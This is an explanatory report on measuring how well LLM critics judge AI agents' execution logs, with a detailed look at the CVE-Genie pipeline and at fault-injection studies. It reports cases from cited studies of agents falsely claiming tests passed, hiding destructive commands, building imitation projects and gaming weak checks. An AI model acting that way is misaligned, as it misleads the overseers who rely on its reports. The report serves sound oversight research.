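# How to evaluate LLM critics that judge agents' execution logs

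## What a critic does and the two errors it can make

An LLM agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly issuing commands or calling software tools and reading the results. Its execution log contains the commands and tool calls, their results and the agent's messages. A critic is a second language model that reads this log and judges the work. In this report, its verdict is either accept or reject, sometimes with written feedback. Researchers also call it a judge, a verifier or an overseer.

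Developers add critics because an agent's own report of success is weak evidence. According to *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), the agent frameworks that dominate current deployments end a step when the agent's output states that it has finished. That statement can contradict the log. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) covers 14 configurations of coding agents, with 18 runs each, and counts the runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without having run any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then reported almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these in five of its 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most configurations never did.

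In a minimal pipeline with a critic, the agent attempts the task and the software around it saves the log. The critic then reads the task and the log and accepts or rejects the work. Accepted work moves on to the next step or to the user. Rejected work goes either to a person or back to the agent for another attempt, usually with the critic's feedback.

Working systems vary this pattern. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for machining rotor blades. Its critic checks each proposed correction for coherence, physical plausibility, safety limits and traceable sources, then accepts it, sends it back with a revised instruction or escalates it to a person. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), two GPT-5 critics read the full history of a subtask and vote Pass, Concern,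 Reject or Malicious. One Reject vote, or Concern votes from more than half of the critics, sends the subtask back with a summary of the objections. One Malicious vote fails it outright. An evaluator can treat such a committee as a single critic that accepts when the combined verdict lets the work proceed.

### A log with an empty test run

Here is an invented log. The task was to make a date parser, written in the programming language Go, accept two-digit years.

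```
$ grep -n "^func Test" parse_test.go
14:func TestParseISO(t *testing.T) {
31:func TestParseShortYear(t *testing.T) {
   (the agent edits parse.go)
$ go test -run TestParseTwoDigitYear
testing: warning: no tests to run
PASS
ok      dates   0.004s
$ echo $?
0
   (closing message) Two-digit years now parse correctly and the test passes.
```

The run ends with PASS, an exit status of 0 (the conventional signal for success) and a confident message, but no test ran. The agent asked for TestParseTwoDigitYear, and the file has only TestParseShortYear. Go reports a pass when the name filter matches no tests. In the change *cmd/go, testing*, Caio Marcelo de Oliveira Filho extended the warning to such runs so that people would spot them. A later proposal to make these runs fail calls the warning "easy to miss" and adds that other programs that launch the tests may drop it. A good critic should notice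 the warning, connect it with the test names a few lines earlier, and conclude that nothing in the log supports the closing message.

A rule about exit codes would not do the same job. The Python test runner pytest returns 5 when it collects no tests (pytest, *Exit codes*), so the rule would catch an empty run in pytest but miss one in Go. A failing test also doesn't always mean that the agent failed, so the critic needs the task as well as the log. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that install software projects and get their tests running. Its critic accepts a log that ends in "5 passed, 2 failed", because the agent's job was to install the project, not to fix its bugs. It rejects a log in which the agent installed everything but ran no tests.

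Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check vacuous if it passes whenever the thing it checks for is absent. They found 47 such checks in their own catalogue of agent loops, in code that had already passed review and shipped. Those checks were hand-written, but an LLM critic that accepts the Go log just because it contains the word PASS makes the same mistake.

Tests that do run can also mislead. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a Qwen3-Coder-30B agent's repair to the web framework Django. The task was to make a wrapper's flush method pass the call on to the underlying output. The agent instead made every write trigger a flush and left the flush method ineffective. The official test still passed because it writes, flushes, writes again and then checks only that a flush happened at some point.

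An agent's tests often pass even though its patch is wrong. In 52% of the 893 Qwen3.6-27B runs covered by *Done, But Still Working* (2026), the agent's first passing test run used the file or module that held the benchmark's hidden tests, yet 28% of the patches from those runs failed the hidden tests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) counts 184 failures in which the last test run passed and the agent then claimed success. In 93 of them, that last run was the repository's own test suite.

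The edit in the invented log may still be correct. The rates defined below compare the critic's verdict with whether the work is actually correct, so rejecting a correct edit for lack of evidence counts as an error, even if the reason is sensible. A team that wants unverified work to count as failed needs to include that in its definition of correct work before anyone labels a log.

### The four outcomes and the rates

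Each verdict on a labelled log falls into one of four cells. "Positive" here means correct work, so a critic gives a positive verdict when it accepts the work.

| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Work is correct | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN), a false rejection |
| Work has failed | False positive (FP), a false acceptance | True negative (TN) |

The rates follow from the counts in these cells.

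| Quantity | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | Share of correct work that the critic accepts | TP / (TP + FN) |
| False rejection rate | Share of correct work that the critic rejects | 1 − TPR |
| False positive rate (FPR), or false acceptance rate | Share of failed work that the critic accepts | FP / (FP + TN) |
| True negative rate (TNR) | Share of failed work that the critic rejects | 1 − FPR |
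| Base rate (q) | Share of all runs that are correct before the critic sees them | (TP + FN) / all runs |
| Youden's J | How much more often the critic accepts correct work than failed work | TPR − FPR |

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and the EnvPilot study both define TPR and TNR in the same way. In the EnvPilot study, Chen, Lin and colleagues had human experts label 460 logs from agents running on DeepSeek-V3-0324, and compared the labels with the verdicts of a DeepSeek-V3 critic. The critic accepted 267 of the 274 successful runs, a TPR of 97.4%, and 2 of the 186 failed runs, an FPR of 1.1%, which gives a J of 0.96. The base rate was 60%. Few critics are likely to do this well, because success in this task means that a test run reached its final report, which is usually visible in the log, while a log often doesn't show whether a patch fixes a bug.

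J is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the quality of the work. A critic that accepted 70% of logs at random, for example, would have a TPR and an FPR of 0.7 each, and so a J of 0. Because J is the difference between the two rates, a lenient critic and a strict one can have the same J. A lenient critic with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.45 has a J of 0.5, and so does a strict critic with a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.05. Signal detection theory measures strictness and ability separately, as the criterion (c) and sensitivity (d′).

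False rejections are also easier to notice than false acceptances. A false rejection causes a retry or is sent to a person for review. After a false acceptance, as Bhardwaj and colleagues point out, the system reports success and no error is raised. A team that learns about its critic only from complaints will therefore hear mostly about false rejections, regardless of how much harm each error does.

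### Papers that count a fault as the positive case

Many studies treat the critic as a fault detector, so their positive case is failed work and their positive verdict is a rejection. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, state this convention openly. Their hit rate is the share of flawed recommendations that the critic rejects, and their false-alarm rate is the share of correct ones that it rejects. The conversion is:

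- TPR = 1 − their false-alarm rate
- FPR = 1 − their hit rate

For example, a critic with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 58% would have an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 42%. Someone who copied the numbers without converting them would think it accepts 99% of correct work, when it rejects 58%. J is 0.41 either way (0.99 − 0.58 or 0.42 − 0.01), because swapping the positive class does not change it.

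The meaning of "false positive" depends on which verdict a paper counts as positive. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the critic's positive verdict is agreement with the model that proposed the answer, so a false positive is an endorsement of wrong work. Under the fault-detector convention, it would be an objection to correct work. It is safest to check how a paper defines the positive case, and to leave the result out if the paper doesn't define it.

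### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. It equals q × TPR + (1 − q) × (1 − FPR), so it depends on the agent's base rate, q, as well as on the critic. If 90% of an agent's runs are correct, a critic that accepts every log is 90% accurate, even though its TPR and FPR are both 1 and its J is 0. The same critic would be 50% accurate on an agent that succeeds half the time.

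Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) give a less extreme example from their work at Meta in *Balanced Accuracy*. They tested two critics on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% broke a safety rule. Critic A caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the clean responses, while critic B caught 57% and passed 92%. B had higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and higher F1, a common score that combines precision and recall and, like accuracy, shifts with the base rate. But A had the higher J (0.61 against 0.49). *Balanced Accuracy* recommends reporting balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, which equals (J + 1)/2 and so ranks critics in the same order as J.

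Their argument for J is about using a critic to compare agents. If a share q of an agent's runs is correct, the critic accepts a share q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR of all its runs. The difference between two agents' accepted shares is therefore J times the difference in their q. With a J of 0.5, an agent that improves from 60% to 70% correct appears to improve by only five points.

The critic with the higher J is not always the better choice for a pipeline. On those 1,000 responses, critic A made 153 mistakes and critic B made 105. If a missed violation were no worse than a needless objection, B would be the better filter for that mix of responses. J measures how well a critic separates good work from bad at its current setting, but choosing a filter also depends on the base rate and how harmful each kind of error is.

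### An error rate is not the share of wrong verdicts

The false rejection rate is the fraction of correct runs that the critic rejects. Someone looking at a queue of rejected runs wants to know what fraction of those rejections are wrong, which can be a very different number.

Suppose a critic judges 1,000 logs, of which 50 record failed work and 950 record correct work. If it catches 90% of the failures and falsely rejects 10% of the correct work, it rejects 45 failed runs and 95 correct ones. Its false rejection rate is 10%, but 95 of its 140 rejections, or 68%, are wrong, because there are 19 times as many correct runs as failed ones.

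In general, the share of rejections that are wrong is q(1 − TPR) divided by q(1 − TPR) + (1 − q)(1 − FPR). For the same critic, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, this share changes with the base rate q as follows.

| Base rate (q) | Share of rejections that are wrong | Share of acceptances that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 31% | 2.7% |
| 95% | 68% | 0.6% |

When the agent improves, an unchanged critic therefore looks worse to the people who review its rejections. The accepted work also looks cleaner, but only because the agent improved.

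Researchers sometimes confuse the two quantities in published results. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, tested a critic on 500 insurance cases in November and December 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both agent and critic. Their table of critic metrics lists a "False Positive Rate" of 12%, but they explain it in the text as the share of the critic's flags that were wrong, about one in eight. A false positive rate is the share of sound cases that the critic flags.

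The paper's other numbers fit the explanation in the text. The critic flagged 45% of the cases, and 12% of 45% is 5.4%, close to the roughly 5% of cases listed elsewhere in the paper as critic false alarms. The paper also uses "false positive" in the opposite sense in its overall results, where it means a risky policy that the system would have wrongly approved. The critic cut these from 18 to 5.

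The mix-up makes little difference to this figure. If all the percentages count cases, the reported catch rate of 87% implies that about 270 of the 500 drafts were sound and that the critic wrongly flagged about 27 of them, a false rejection rate near 10%. That rate is close to the share of rejections that were wrong because almost half of the drafts had errors. The difference is much larger in the worked example, where the agent fails one time in twenty. A reader who mistook the 10% false rejection rate for the share of rejections that are wrong would expect 14 wrong rejections among the 140, but there are 95.

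## How one agent pipeline selected its critics

CVE-Genie is a system of LLM agents that reproduces published software vulnerabilities. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* and chose its critics by comparing the true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) of several models.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entry is the public record of a vulnerability, which is a security flaw in particular versions of a program. The entries often leave out what researchers need to study the flaw, such as instructions for installing the affected version or a test that shows the flaw is there. CVE-Genie tries to produce this missing material automatically. It reproduced 428 of the 841 vulnerabilities in its largest trial, at an average cost of $2.77 per vulnerability.

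The pipeline has three stages, each with its own critic. In the setup stage, an agent installs the affected version of the program. In the exploit stage, an agent writes a script that triggers the flaw. In the verifier stage, an agent writes a second script that runs the exploit and checks whether it worked. The setup and exploit critics read execution logs, while the verifier critic mainly judges the verifier script. All three give a verdict and written feedback. The researchers count correct work as the positive case, so their rates need no conversion.

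Before the verifier critic sees a script, an ordinary program runs the script and sends it back to the agent if it crashes or doesn't report success. The critic therefore judges only scripts that appear to work. In one run, the agent's first script treated any output containing the name of the expected error as proof of success, so a program that just printed the name would have passed. After the critic's feedback, the agent wrote a script that also checked the program's version and where in the code the error occurred.

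### The five steps

The researchers chose the agents and critics using 60 vulnerabilities from 56 software projects. All 60 became public after January 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models, so no model could have learned about them in training. Forty came from the 25 categories of software weakness ranked most dangerous, and the other 20 were a random sample from the remaining categories.

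The researchers first shortlisted models. An agent that installs software makes many tool calls, and a strong reasoning model could cost $10 to $20 per vulnerability, so they considered only faster, cheaper models for that job. A critic needs only one call per log, so they could afford stronger models. They tested the same five critics at every stage: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek R1.

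Next, they chose the agent for each stage by scoring the candidates' work by hand. For the setup stage, they looked up the official installation instructions and wrote down the expected commands and final state. They compared these with the log of each run that the agent had reported as successful. They also inspected the installed software, for example by asking a program for its version number or checking that a server was running. This evidence came from outside the log, so the critic and the people labelling the work were less likely to both be misled by it. The best setup agent, o4-mini, installed 32 of the 60 projects correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly gave up, and Qwen 3 often described the installation steps without carrying them out.

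The third step was to write the critic's prompt from the mistakes that the agents had made. At the setup stage, three mistakes kept recurring:

- When an installation failed, the agent built a simplified imitation of the project.
- The agent installed the latest version of a package instead of the vulnerable one.
- The agent assumed that a server had started without checking it.

The researchers wrote the setup critic's prompt to catch these mistakes. At the other two stages, the recurring faults matched the criteria the researchers had used for hand-scoring, so they put those criteria into the prompts. For example, a valid exploit had to trigger the flaw visibly, match the published description and run against the real software.

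The fourth step was to measure each critic's TPR and TNR. If two critics tied on one rate, the researchers preferred the critic with the higher value on the other. They then picked the critic with the "best trade-off", a term they don't define.

Finally, they ran the chosen agent and critic together to see whether the critic's feedback was correct and whether the agent could act on it. TPR and TNR measure only the critic's verdicts, and a critic can correctly reject a run but still give the agent unhelpful advice.

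### The critics chosen at each stage

The table shows the choices and the hand-scored results of the winning agents. The setup figure is out of all 60 vulnerabilities, while the totals of 27 and 14 at the later stages seem to count only the runs that the agent itself reported as successful.

| Stage | Agent chosen | Correct work by that agent | Critic chosen | Rounds of feedback allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
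| Setup | o4-mini | 32 of 60 | o3 | 1 |
| Exploit | o3 | 13 of 27 | o4-mini | 1 |
| Verifier | o3 | 13 of 14 | o3 | Up to 5 |

Ullah and colleagues plot the critics' rates as bar charts and give only their ranking in the text. In a revised version of the paper, they note that they released the logs from the critic evaluations, so other researchers can recompute the rates.

On setup logs, o3 had the highest TPR and TNR, so the choice was easy. Most of its false rejections were of projects that needed external hardware. These projects were installed correctly, but the exploit agent couldn't have used them, so rejecting them did little harm. If the researchers had defined a correct setup as one the next stage could use, these rejections would have counted as true negatives and o3's TPR would have been higher. Its other false rejections included valid installations whose logs contained too few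 checks after the installation.

Choosing a critic for the exploit stage was harder. o3 was too strict and rejected correct exploits, and it gave too much weight to code formatting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted nearly every exploit, so its TPR and FPR were both high and its J was probably close to 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro often missed that an agent hadn't fully verified its exploit. The researchers chose o4-mini because it had the best balance of TPR and TNR.

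The prompt may explain part of o3's strictness. It listed incorrect script formatting among the faults to look for, because a later program had to run the script and the researchers had scored the format by hand. A model that applied this item too broadly would reject working exploits over trivial details. The researchers don't report rewording the item and testing o3 again, so their result applies to o3 with that prompt, and a different prompt might have changed the critics' ranking.

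At the verifier stage, only o3 found subtle but critical flaws in the checking logic. The other models gave weak criticism or none. The agent that wrote the scripts also ran on o3, so this stage used the same model as author and critic.

The best critic differed between stages, though the candidates were the same and the vulnerabilities came from the same set of 60. If the researchers had tested only setup logs and used the winner in every stage, they would have put an overly strict critic in the exploit stage.

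### Whether feedback helped

At the setup stage, the agent usually fixed minor problems, such as too few checks, after one round of feedback. Basic failures, such as building an imitation of the project, remained even after five rounds. The researchers therefore allowed only one round, which fixed most of what feedback could fix without using much of the $5 and 45 minutes allowed for each vulnerability.

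The exploit stage gave a similar result. Starting from the 32 correct setups, o3 as the agent and o4-mini as the critic produced 16 valid exploits, three of which needed the critic's feedback. That fits the earlier test, in which o3 produced 13 valid exploits on its own. Again, the agent mostly fixed small omissions, while deeper errors persisted.

Feedback helped more with the verifier scripts. The agent produced 15 accurate scripts for the 16 valid exploits, and the critic's feedback improved four of them. One script needed four rounds of feedback from the critic and the mechanical check combined, so the researchers set the limit at five.

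A correct rejection is more useful when the agent can fix the problem, because it can lead the agent to turn failed work into correct work. When the agent can't fix it, as with the imitation projects, a rejection only keeps the failed work out of the results, and more attempts with the same feedback mostly waste money.

### What happened without critics

The researchers also ran an ablation, removing parts of CVE-Genie to see how much each contributed. They tested it on 15 vulnerabilities that the full system had reproduced consistently. Without critics, it reproduced eight of the 15, and false reproductions rose by 47%. Without any feedback loops, it reproduced five. A single agent doing all the work reproduced none.

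The 47% probably means seven of the 15 vulnerabilities, because the researchers report the fall from 15 to five as 67%, which is ten of 15. If so, the seven missing reproductions and the seven false ones are the same cases. The system without critics would still have reported success on all 15 vulnerabilities but been wrong about seven, so a count of reported successes would have shown no difference.

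It is less clear which critics prevented the errors. The paper describes the ablation as removing the verifier critic and accepting any script that passed the mechanical check, but its results refer to removing "critic agents" in general. Removing the verifier critic alone seems unlikely to cause seven errors in 15, because o3 wrote 13 valid scripts out of 14 without that critic in the selection tests. The ablation may have removed the other critics too. The results may also differ because the selection test started from exploits that people had already checked, whereas in a full run a bad exploit can reach the verifier stage and get a script that confirms it.

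The comparison also favours the full system. It scored 15 out of 15 because the researchers chose vulnerabilities it could already reproduce, so changing the system could lower the score but not raise it. Some of the drop might have appeared if they had rerun the full system unchanged. Run-to-run variation is a weaker explanation for the false reproductions, because the full system would still have the check meant to catch them.

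### An audit of the final verdicts

*CVE-Genie* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, adds a check of the system's verdicts in the large trial. The researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 reported successes and 50 reported failures by hand, using the same criteria as before. All 50 successes were correct. In 12 of the 50 failures, the exploit was correct but the system had rejected it because the agents had left too little proof or detail in the logs.

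These figures are shares of wrong verdicts, not error rates, so a rough estimate of the TPR also needs the totals. If 24% of all 413 failures were correct exploits, the system missed about 99. It accepted 428, so it accepted about 81% of the correct exploits it produced. This estimate covers the whole pipeline, including its three critics, mechanical check, budget limits and up to three runs per vulnerability, so the TPR of any single critic could be quite different.

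The FPR is probably low, because none of the 50 sampled successes was false. But a sample of 50 could miss a low error rate, and even a 2% rate would mean eight or nine false reproductions among the 428 successes.

Ullah and colleagues link the 12 wrong rejections to their selection tests, in which they say all critics had a higher TNR than TPR. That can't be true of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the exploit stage if it accepted nearly everything, because its TPR would then be close to 1 and its TNR close to 0. They may mean only the critics they chose, and for those the pattern suits the system's purpose. Other researchers will use the reproductions to test security tools, so accepting a false one could spoil their results, while rejecting a valid one only makes the collection smaller.

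### Weak points in the selection test

The number of correct runs fell from 32 for setups to 13 for exploits, so a single verdict changes the TPR by about three percentage points for setups and almost eight for exploits. At the verifier stage, only one of the winning agent's 14 scripts was invalid, so a TNR based on those scripts alone could only be 0 or 1. The critics may also have judged work by the losing agents, which would have given them more failures to find, but the description of the test doesn't include this detail. It also omits confidence intervals, which would be wide with so few logs.

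More runs would have helped. CVE-Genie later reproduced 38 of the same 60 vulnerabilities when the researchers ran it repeatedly on the ones that had failed. They could have collected those extra logs before choosing the critics for the later stages, but would have had to label them by hand.

The researchers also seem to have written the prompts and scored the critics on the same runs. They say they refined the prompts while testing the models on the 60 vulnerabilities, and they mention no separate logs for measuring the rates. A critic whose prompt lists the mistakes in those logs should find them more easily than new ones, which would inflate its TNR. The comparison between critics is probably less affected, because each candidate had the same kind of help, but it could still favour a model that follows a checklist well over one that is better at finding unlisted mistakes. A team that copies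 the procedure can avoid both problems by writing the prompt from some of its logs and measuring the rates on others.

The audit found no false successes in its sample, and most of the 841 vulnerabilities in the large trial were not among the 60. This suggests that the pipeline as a whole also worked on new cases. The audit doesn't show how much each critic contributed, or that the researchers would have chosen the same models if they had used separate logs.

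The later critics also faced easier conditions in testing than they do in use. The researchers started the exploit tests from setups they had confirmed by hand, and the verifier tests from exploits they had confirmed. In a full run, some of the work that reaches a critic builds on work that an earlier critic wrongly accepted. A log may then show an exploit that works, but against the wrong version of the program. The tests don't measure how well the exploit critic catches this.

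The tie-break rule covers only a few cases. It doesn't help, for example, when critic A has a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.60, and critic B has a TPR of 0.70 and a TNR of 0.85. B has the higher J (0.55 against 0.50), but the better choice also depends on the base rate and on how serious each kind of error is. A team should decide how serious each error is before it sees the results. The exploit stage involved this kind of choice, between a lenient critic, a strict one and one in between. The researchers don't say how they weighed TPR against TNR.

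When there are few logs, an exact tie is also weak evidence that two critics are equally good. Two critics that each accept 11 of 13 correct exploits have the same measured TPR, but on a larger set one might accept far more correct work than the other. The tie-break would then pick a critic by its TNR, which the same small test may have measured just as poorly.

All five candidate critics are models from 2025, so their ranking is of little use for choosing a critic now. The procedure is still usable, but a team that adopts it needs to repeat the hand-scoring and prompt-writing as well as the comparison of critics. The published prompts target mistakes that 2025 agents made, such as building an imitation of a project they couldn't install. A newer agent may rarely do that and may fail in ways the prompts don't cover.

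## Building a set of labelled logs and estimating the two rates

To measure a critic's TPR and FPR, an evaluator needs a set of logs with a correct verdict for each. The CVE-Genie researchers got their verdicts by inspecting the agents' work by hand. Other teams run a script that checks the final state of the environment, pay experts to read the logs, or insert faults into runs known to be correct. Each method produces its own kinds of labelling errors, which distort the measured rates.

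### Checks of the final state

Many agent benchmarks include a script for each task that compares the agent's output, such as a database record, a file or an answer, with the expected result. An expert has to write the script, but labelling each additional run then takes almost no extra work.

These scripts often reject correct work. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared the official scripts of several web-agent benchmarks with expert judgments. The scripts accepted only 55.9% of the runs the experts judged successful, and the experts judged 16% of the accepted runs to be failures. In one task, the user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that gives the right answer in a full sentence fails, because the script accepts only the exact words "Acadia National Park".

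*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 runs that the scripts of five benchmarks had scored as failures. In 10.7% of them, the agent had completed the task. In another 4.7%, the task or its environment was broken, as when an agent had to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. WebArena's scripts had rejected correct work in 5 of 23 runs, and WorkArena's in none of 24.

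A perfect critic would look flawed when scored against such labels. Its measured TPR on the AgentRewardBench runs would be 84%, because it would reject the 16% of script-approved runs that had failed. On the runs that Dong and colleagues audited, its measured FPR would be about 11%. A critic that made the same mistakes as the scripts would score better than the perfect one.

Scripts also accept failed work when the fault leaves no trace in the final state. *NFTBench* (2026) tests agents that trade digital collectibles on a blockchain. A check of the final state accepted 63 of 3,195 recorded runs that a check of the full log rejected. In 43 of these, the agent had granted a forbidden approval, which lets another account move its tokens. An agent can withdraw an approval before the run ends, so the final state looks normal.

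Some teams correct the scripts' labels by hand. *AJ-Bench* (2026) started from script labels for office tasks and then inspected every run, because the scripts missed edge cases. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) removed suspect tasks instead. One of its data-analysis tasks didn't mention rounding, and the script rejected an agent that had computed the right averages and rounded them to two decimal places. *Counsel* dropped every task that two strong models failed more than half the time. That removed some badly specified tasks, but it also made the remaining set easier.

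### Expert labels

Experts can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form, but they are slow and make mistakes. For AgentRewardBench, six researchers who work on web agents reviewed 1,302 runs by agents based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. They looked at the screenshots, actions and stated reasoning, and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself. A second expert relabelled one batch of runs and agreed with the first on whether the agent had succeeded 89.3% of the time.

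A later check found more errors than that agreement might suggest. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 AgentRewardBench runs labelled as successes and judged eight to be failures. In one of the eight, the agent was supposed to open the listing that showed a desktop screenshot but opened one that showed a mobile screenshot. The paper calls 8/30 a false positive rate, but it is the share of "success" labels that the expert judged wrong.

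Expert time is the main expense. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked every faulty step in 148 logs of agents that answered research questions or fixed software. Each log took 30 to 40 minutes and cost $12.66. Four rounds of checking brought the total time to almost two hours per log. For *AgentHorizon* (2026), professional annotators designed long computer tasks and carried them out themselves. This took more than 1,960 hours for 850 runs, or over two hours each.

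An evaluator can't always reuse these collections to measure both rates. The TRAIL annotators found errors in 144 of the 148 logs, which leaves only four clean logs for measuring false rejections. Many of these errors are minor, such as bad formatting, so a log with an error may still record a completed task.

The Counsel dataset has a different gap, because its annotators reviewed only the steps in agents' logs to which an LLM critic had objected. They did this to save time, and spent 20 to 30 minutes per log. They found that 287 of the 1,131 objections, about a quarter, were unjustified. They therefore measured how often an objection was right, but not how many errors the critics missed. The data still allow a relative comparison, because the critics judged the same logs. On the data-science tasks, GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning effort raised 33 fully correct objections and Qwen3-235B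 raised 19, so GPT-OSS-120B caught about 74% more, but the share of all errors that either critic caught is unknown.

A cheaper design is to let the critic judge everything and then label a sample of its acceptances and a sample of its rejections. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), three annotators who couldn't see the critic's scores re-scored 480 runs that the critic had accepted and 480 that it had rejected. Of the accepted runs, 475 were fully successful, and so were 25 of the rejected ones. The paper calls the second figure, 5.2%, a false-negative rate, but it is the share of rejections that were wrong. To get the TPR, an evaluator also needs the share of all runs that the critic accepts, written *a* here:

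TPR = 0.990*a* / (0.990*a* + 0.052(1 − *a*))

If the critic accepts 80% of all runs, its TPR is 99% and its FPR is 4%. If it accepts 20%, the same audit gives a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 0.3%.

### Faults injected into correct runs

An evaluator can also take a correct run, change one step and replay the affected commands so that the rest of the log stays consistent. The evaluator then knows the label and the type and position of the fault without having to annotate the log by hand. Software engineers have long used the same idea, called mutation testing, to check whether a set of tests catches bugs. Most of the effort goes into building an environment where the evaluator can verify correct runs and replay altered ones.

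Each faulty run also has a clean original for comparison. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) builds 637 such pairs and subtracts a critic's rate of objections to the clean runs from its rate of objections to the faulty ones. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) made 416 faulty copies of 193 correct runs in MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents read patient records and order drugs and tests. Ghafouri also made 60 copies with harmless edits, such as an extra zero after a decimal, to check that critics weren't just reacting to the editing.

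The originals have to be correct, and a benchmark's own script may not establish that. Ghafouri deleted a required look-up of a lab result from 38 runs, and all 38 still passed the MedAgentBench script. A run therefore had to pass a stricter check of each step before it could serve as an original.

### trajectory-judge: 300 faults and their originals

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) used injected faults to show how a critic can appear to catch faults that it can't see. The agent handles refunds at a simulated customer-support desk. A correct agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, refunds the authorised amount or escalates the case, and then replies. Mohammadi generated 100 correct runs with a fixed script and 300 runs with one fault each, 50 for each of six fault types.

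Mohammadi ran the main critic, a small open model called Qwen2.5 14B, in two set-ups in August 2026. In one, it received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, and had to judge whether the reply resolved the case. In the other, it received the full log and had to check each step against the procedure. The table shows the share of faulty runs that the critic rejected. The number in brackets is the paired difference, which is that share minus the share of the faulty runs' clean originals that it rejected.

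| Injected fault | Does the reply change? | Request and reply only | Full log, check each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Issues a refund without checking eligibility | No | 74% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
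| Stops before resolving the case | Yes | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) |

Overall, the critic that saw only the request and reply rejected 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the clean ones. For four of the six fault types, the reply in the faulty run was identical to the reply in the clean original, so the critic received the same input for both. It gave the same verdict in all 151 of these pairs that Mohammadi could compare, and no critic, however capable, could tell the two runs apart from this input. The critic rejected 74% of the refunds made without an eligibility check, but only because it would have rejected those replies anyway. An evaluator who tested it only on faulty runs would have counted those rejections as detected faults.

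Even with clean runs included, comparing the two overall rates overstates the critic's performance. Subtracting 33% from 61% gives a J of 0.28, while the paired difference is only +0.16. The two figures differ because the critic rejected runs much more often in some situations than in others. It rejected 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in a refund, but only 10 of the 66 that ended in an escalation. Two of the fault types can occur only when a refund is due, so the faulty set contained more refunds than the clean set. Pairing removes this effect by comparing each faulty run with a clean run of the same case.

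The next table gives each critic's overall results. Mohammadi counts a fault as the positive case, so the rates here are converted. The paired differences cover the 251 faults whose originals were among the 100 clean runs tested.

| Critic | TPR | FPR | J | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, request and reply only | 67% | 39% | 0.28 | +0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, full log, check each step | 100% | 14% | 0.86 | +0.83 |
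| The same, majority vote of three runs | 99% | 16% | 0.83 | +0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full log, check each step | 0% | 1% | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hand-written rules | 100% | 33% | 0.67 | +0.60 |

Given the full log and the instruction to check each step, Qwen2.5 14B caught 86% of the faults and rejected none of the 100 clean runs. Of the 43 faults it missed, 41 were invented promises in the reply. Given the same log and instruction, Llama 3.1 8B rejected 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Its catch rate of 99% is the highest in the table and its F1 for detecting faults is a respectable 0.85, but its verdicts don't help separate clean runs from faulty ones.

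The two Qwen set-ups differ in both the input and the instruction. In October 2026, Mohammadi tested the other two combinations to separate the effects. When the critic was given only the reply but was told to check each step, its paired difference on the four fault types with an unchanged reply was about zero. When it was given the full log but was told to judge only the reply, the difference was +0.69. With both the full log and the instruction to check each step, it was +1.00. The critic therefore needed the log to detect these faults, and the instruction to check each step added the remaining 0.31 when it had the log.

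Ghafouri found the same pattern with six open models, including Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 120B. All of these figures come from prompts that told the critic to examine each step. When the critics saw only the final answer, they rejected 54% of the correct runs, and their paired difference on faults that left the answer unchanged was −0.01. When they also saw the agent's tool calls, they rejected 39% of the correct runs and the difference rose to +0.46. Adding the record system's responses reduced the rejections to 7% and raised the difference to +0.81.

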